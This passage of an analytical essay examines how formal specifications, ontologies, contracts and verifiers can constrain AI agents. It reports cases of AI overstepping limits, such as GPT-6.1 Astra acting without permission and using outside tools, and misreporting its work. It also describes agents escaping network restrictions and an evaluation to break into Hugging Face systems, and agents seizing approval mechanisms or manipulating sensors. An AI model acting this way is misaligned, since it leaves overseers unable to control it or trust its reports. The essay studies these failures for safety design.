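A goal can also be precise but incomplete. Suppose crate7 must be in bay 4 by 10:15. The robot drags the crate across a power cable, unplugs a freezer and arrives at 10:12. It has met the goal, and it has broken no norm because nobody thought to write one about freezers. Adding that norm would protect the freezer but not other things in the robot's way, such as a water pipe or a ladder with someone on it.

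The usual remedy is to list permitted actions instead of forbidden results. For example, the designer might permit a robot to drive in marked lanes, lift crates that have a barcode and set them down in marked bays. The robot cannot do anything else until somebody permits it. The designer then has to foresee only what the job requires, which is a much shorter list than everything that could go wrong.

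Restricting agents to permitted actions makes them less useful. If a cardboard box blocks the lane, the robot stops, although a person would step around it. Under SecureGARD's restrictions, agents completed fewer ordinary tasks in most of the tests. A list of permitted actions also cannot rule out every side effect. If the freezer's cable lies across a marked lane, a permitted action can still unplug the freezer.

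Dalrymple and colleagues also require that an agent be able to satisfy the specification completely. An agent can do this with the goal "at most 1 gram of dirt on the floor", but one told to "collect as much dirt as possible" always has a reason to do more, including tipping dirt out to collect it again. A bounded goal gives an agent less reason to cause side effects that the specification leaves out, though it doesn't list them.

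These replies support only a weaker version of premise 2, which is that people can specify useful limits for a narrow setting without specifying everything they want.

### Evidence that the agent cannot change

Premise 3 fails when a term such as "occupied" refers to a detector's output and the detector is wrong. Changing the axioms cannot fix this. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to organise language-model agents, recommends linking an ontology's concepts to observations and recording the time and source of each observation.

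Recording the source of evidence matters most when the agent itself supplies it. If a cleaning robot reports "floor clean" after each run, the checker has only the robot's own assessment of its work. A dirt sensor that belongs to the building is a better source, because the robot's policy can learn to change its readings only by changing how dirty the floor is, covering the sensor or tampering with it. A supervisor can look for covering and tampering. The sensor can still be wrong, but its errors are less likely to coincide with the robot's failures.

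### Deciding in time

Premise 4 seems easy to meet for simple rules, and the restricted profiles of OWL exist partly to keep reasoning fast. Rules about consequences are harder. To decide whether an action will injure someone, a program has to predict what will happen, and the prediction may take longer than the action.

A robot driving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.75 m during a half-second check. If it then needs 0.6 m to brake, the check has to start at least 1.35 m before the point where the robot must stop.

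Designers can check a simpler and stricter rule instead. To check "The robot will not hit anyone", they have to forecast how people will move. To check "The robot drives at no more than 0.3 m/s when anyone is within 2 m", they need two measurements and can get a result almost immediately. But the stricter rule also slows the robot when the person is behind it and walking away, so designers again give up some usefulness for certainty.

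Designers can also make the robot stop whenever the checker has not returned a result in time. This works only if stopping is safe. If the rule being checked is to keep fire exits clear, a robot that stops in front of one breaks that rule while it waits. The reply to premise 4 is therefore good for rules that designers can reduce to measurements, but weaker for rules about distant consequences.

### Declared and operative goals

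An agent's declared goal is the one written in its specification. Its operative goal is the one it actually pursues, which an observer has to infer from its behaviour in different situations. The two usually match in a hand-programmed agent whose code queries the specification at each step, but in a trained agent they can differ without any visible sign.

Suppose a warehouse trains a robot to deliver crates to bay 4, and a green light hangs above bay 4 throughout the training. A policy that drives to bay 4 and a policy that drives to the green light earn the same rewards, and the declared goal for both is "crate in bay 4". The policies behave differently only when someone moves the light to bay 6. A reasoner cannot detect the problem beforehand, because the ontology contains the declared goal but not the policy's parameters.

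Dalrymple and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from writing the goal correctly. An agent trained to maximise people's approval may learn to do what they want or to take control of the mechanism that records their approval, since both would produce a high score.

OpenAI described a related failure in September 2026, when it held back its language model GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain also mentioned problems with how the model reported its work to the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that the model could continue with a task without asking the user for permission and sometimes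 turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

The reports show that a capable model failed to follow limits that were clear enough for testers to judge it against. They don't show that the model had a hidden goal or would have ignored an ontology, because neither report gives the rate of these failures or the form in which users had stated the limits. OpenAI could check the behaviour, at least well enough to cancel the release, but training had not given the company reliable control over the model.

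Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Persistence helps when the obstacle is a software bug but does harm when the obstacle is a permission the user has not granted. If a model doesn't distinguish between these obstacles, training it to persist can make it both more useful and harder to control.

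Inaccurate reports from the model also affect checking. If a supervisor's record is the model's own account of its work, errors in that account undermine premise 3 as well as premise 5.

### Limits that hold whatever the agent aims at

A designer who can't make the declared goal guide an agent's behaviour can still limit what the agent is able to do. A robot that heads for the green light cannot leave crates in front of a fire exit if other software blocks every command to set one down there. The specification then affects the robot's behaviour through the software that filters its commands.

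In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) apply this approach to language-model agents. They begin with an incident from late 2025, in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000 because the system had no budget or stopping condition. They argue that telling a model its budget isn't enough, because earlier research found that models often exceed a tight budget stated in the prompt.

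They define a contract as a tuple of seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

Here I and O specify the input and output, S lists the skills the agent may use, R sets budgets, T sets the permitted duration, Φ contains the criteria for success, and Ψ contains the conditions that end the contract. An agent with a contract for data analysis cannot make payments, even if it has technical access to payment software. If cᵢ is the amount of resource i the agent has consumed and bᵢ is its budget, the contract ends as soon as cᵢ ≥ bᵢ for any resource, regardless of the agent's aims. In one experiment, contracts reduced the number of text units processed in a repetitive workflow by 90%.

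An agent can slightly exceed the limit in the formula, because the software gets the figure for a model's consumption only after each response. An agent that has used 98,000 units of a 100,000-unit budget can produce a response of 5,000 and finish at 103,000. The delay hardly matters for a budget, but it would matter for an action that nobody can undo.

Like other forms of regimentation, such limits are better at preventing things than at achieving them. The clause for success says that a contract is fulfilled when

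Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

where 1[φᵢ] is 1 if criterion φᵢ holds and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the criterion's weight and θ is a threshold. If the agent falls short, the contract expires, but the operator still has no report. The weights can also let through a result that nobody wanted. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5, completeness 0.3 and review by a person 0.2, with a threshold of 0.8. An accurate, complete report that nobody has reviewed fulfils the contract.

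The other weakness is that an agent may find a way around the limit. Digital Trends also describes an OpenAI agent that slipped through a gap in the company's network restrictions during training, and agents that escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. Limits on actions were in place in both cases, but the agents reached something the limits did not cover. The reply to the objection about operative goals is therefore sound only where the enforcing software covers every route to the forbidden result, which is harder to establish for more capable agents.

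### Accountability

Checking an agent's conduct after the event can also help control it, if the agent expects consequences. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, review research on accountability in human institutions and apply it to software agents. In the process they describe, one party gives an account of its conduct, and the other questions it, passes judgement and may impose a sanction. They argue that a rational agent would prioritise the goals it may have to answer for. An explicit goal helps because both parties can refer to the same standard.

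Ye and Tan doubt that this works for language-model agents, because developers typically create such an agent for one task and then discard it, which leaves nothing to sanction. In the simulated market, however, fines did change the behaviour of language-model agents that read about them in later rounds. Accountability may therefore influence an agent during a long task, but lessons from a finished task have to reach the people who will configure the next agent.

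Cranefield and Oren see improving the wider system as a separate purpose of accountability. When an agent explains why a delivery failed, the other party may learn that the rule was impossible to follow and can then change it. But this requires accurate explanations, which GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably provide.

### Ontological crises

A correct specification may become wrong when the agent's environment changes. A hospital might forbid cleaning robots to enter occupied rooms and later replace its rooms with open bays separated by curtains. If the ontology has no axiom that a bay is a kind of room, the prohibition no longer applies to most patients. Robots could then enter occupied bays without the reasoner finding a contradiction or the log recording a violation.

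The agent's own concepts can change too. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the problem that arises when an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one, but its goal refers to things in the old model. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal may no longer refer to anything in the model it uses for planning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

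In his worked example, an agent models a corridor as four places in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The goal assigned a value to each of four places, so it has to be translated to apply to five.

De Blanc looks for a mapping φ from the new model to the old one, and another mapping back. A good pair lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about where the agent will be after a move and what it will see. A program starts from random mappings and improves them step by step, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The best result from ten runs was, in rounded figures:

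| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent values each new place by the average value of its matches:

U₁(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U₀(o)

Here U₀ is the old goal and U₁ is the new one, while s is a place in the new model and o is a place in the old one. The right end gets a value of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect.

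The answer is less obvious if the original goal was to stand in place 2. The same mapping would then give place 2 a value of 1 and the middle of the corridor a value of about 0.5, so the agent would treat standing in the middle as half a success. No designer decided that, and the original goal can't be used to check whether it is right.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He also considers defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, since these stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the corridor, and an agent with such a goal may find it easier to manipulate the readings than to do what the designers want.

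An ontological crisis is more serious for control than for checking. A supervisor's software can keep its own ontology, with a sensor at the right end of the corridor, so its verdicts will not change when the agent revises its model, although the agent's plans will, because they depend on the translated goal. Checking also fails when the supervisor's terms no longer fit the world, as with the hospital bays. In practice, people can review the specification whenever the building, the equipment or the agent's model changes, but this keeps premise 6 true only if somebody notices the change.

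### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues give the most ambitious positive answer to these objections. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, built from three components:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

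The specification has to meet premises 1 and 2, the world model has to meet premises 3 and 6, and the verifier has to meet premise 4. Premise 5 now has to be proved instead of assumed. The method doesn't depend on how developers built the AI system, and a verifier can check a proposed output even when nobody understands the network that generated it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 2, the specification is written in ordinary language and interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect. At level 3, people write formal rules for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions. At level 4, the rules use logic but rely on neural networks to recognise things such as people. Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in every situation. The proposal doesn't require level 7, so the objection that nobody can write down all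 human values mostly doesn't apply to it.

The case for proof starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also credit better civil engineering theory with making bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate is now below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports having a theory, but an AI agent, unlike a bridge, could search for weaknesses in the calculations that certified it.

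The main objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They make three replies. One is that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This doesn't overstate what is proved, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With ε = 0.001, it is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Somebody also has to estimate ε, because its value can't be derived from the proof.

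They also argue that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system might cause great harm using a model that covers only its own plan, while guaranteeing safety requires a model that covers every way the harm could happen. Even if a neural network contains a good model, people may not be able to audit it.

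Their strongest remaining reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, an engineer might judge a self-driving car safe after a million miles of testing. The engineer is then assuming, without saying so, that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test. The judgement may be wrong if they start to drive more aggressively around such cars. Writing the assumption down gives someone a reason to monitor how other drivers behave.

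The proposal is most persuasive for systems with a narrow job and a well-understood environment, where engineers already routinely write safety specifications. For a general assistant that advises people about their lives, both the specification and the world model are still unsolved problems, as the proposal's proponents largely acknowledge.

### Rules in natural language

A rival position is that language-model agents should read rules in ordinary language and reason about them before they act. Bandara, Gore and colleagues argue in *Think Before You Act* (2026) that external filters cannot handle situations outside their rules, whereas an agent that understands a rule's purpose can extend it to a new case. This would address Fuller's example, because a language model might see that a truck displayed as a war memorial poses none of the dangers that a ban on vehicles is meant to prevent.

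In one system, software inserts the applicable rules into the agent's prompt before each step. The rules are layered, with separate layers for the whole organisation, the workflow, the individual agent and temporary situations. When rules conflict, the more general layer takes precedence. Each rule includes a reason. The agent must decide whether to proceed, correct its plan or refer the decision to a person, and it records its reasoning.

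The team tested this on software that orders stock for supermarkets:

| Situation | Correct response | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 |
| Submitting an order for $45,000, when orders above $10,000 need approval | Refer to a person | 9 of 10 |
| Contacting a supplier missing from the register | Correct the plan | 9 of 10 |
| Replacing a supplier during a disruption | Refer to a person | 10 of 10 |

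The agent made 38 of 40 decisions correctly. If the runs were independent, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Bandara and colleagues emphasise that all 19 referrals to a person were justified. But 20 runs called for a referral, so the agent failed to refer one of the ten large orders, a mistake that a program comparing 45,000 with 10,000 would not have made.

The rule to contact only suppliers in the register already covers the unregistered supplier, and a simple lookup would have caught it. The case therefore does not support the paper's claim that the agent can generalise beyond its rules. The experiment also did not test an external filter, so it cannot support the claim that reasoning about rules produces better compliance than enforcing them from outside.

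The argument about new situations is still good, because formal rules are brittle and people run most organisations with rules written in prose. Bandara and colleagues concede that the same question can get different answers on different runs, that an attacker may talk the agent into breaking a rule, and that nobody has systematically tested their system against such attacks. They recommend adding a deterministic filter where an application needs the same answer every time.

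That recommendation suggests a sensible division of work, with formal limits for thresholds, registers and irreversible actions, and prose rules for cases that call for judgement about a rule's purpose. The reasoning step also added 0.65 seconds on average, which is negligible for a purchase order, but a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel almost a metre in that time.

### Making values explicit

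An organisation has to decide what it values, whether it writes its rules formally or in prose. Feng and colleagues say that an ontology can make a system's goals and constraints explicit and verifiable, but cannot decide which values the system should adopt. An ontology can record who set a goal, how important the goal is, what the agent may do to achieve it and what evidence would show that it is complete.

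Suppose a hospital's night manager wants robots to deliver linen before 06:00, and the ward sister wants silence until 07:00. If both wishes are written in a prompt, the result may be a compromise that nobody chose, such as slow deliveries to half of the wards. If they are written as goals in an ontology, with axioms stating that deliveries make noise and that silence excludes noise, a program can report the conflict before the night begins. It can also report that both goals have the same priority and that the hospital has named nobody to decide between them. The hospital still has to choose, but it knows that it must and who wants what.

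This benefit is more modest than control, and it doesn't depend on premise 5. But people have to state their disagreements, which some organisations avoid for good reasons. For example, two departments may be able to work under a vague policy that neither would accept in precise form.

### The cost of writing and maintaining an ontology

All these benefits depend on people writing the ontology and keeping it correct. Feng and colleagues say that maintaining an ontology as tasks and environments change involves version control, compatibility checks between versions, data migration, and a way to undo bad changes. They don't estimate the hours or money this takes. Zhou's team generated tools from ontologies cheaply, but those ontologies already existed.

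Whether an ontology saves more time than it takes depends largely on how often the domain changes. In an invented example, a warehouse spends 200 hours building an ontology and 10 hours a month maintaining it. Automatic checks cut the time staff spend reviewing logs from 30 hours a month to 5. The net saving is 25 − 10 = 15 hours a month, so the warehouse recovers the initial 200 hours after a little over 13 months. If frequent changes to the warehouse raise maintenance to 20 hours a month, this takes 40 months. At 25 hours or more, the warehouse never recovers the time, although it might still accept the extra work to prevent a serious accident.

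Language models may reduce the labour. Feng and colleagues describe systems in which models extract concepts from documents, match terms between ontologies and propose repairs. They consider unconstrained generation unreliable, because meanings drift and contradictions appear as the ontology grows. They therefore want models to propose changes, while reasoners, SHACL validators, regression tests and human reviewers decide which to accept.

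This arrangement would shift much of the work from writing axioms to reviewing them. People would still have to catch proposals that are consistent but wrong, a kind of judgement that participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment found difficult. If models produce axioms faster than people can examine them, an organisation may end up with a large, consistent ontology that nobody understands.
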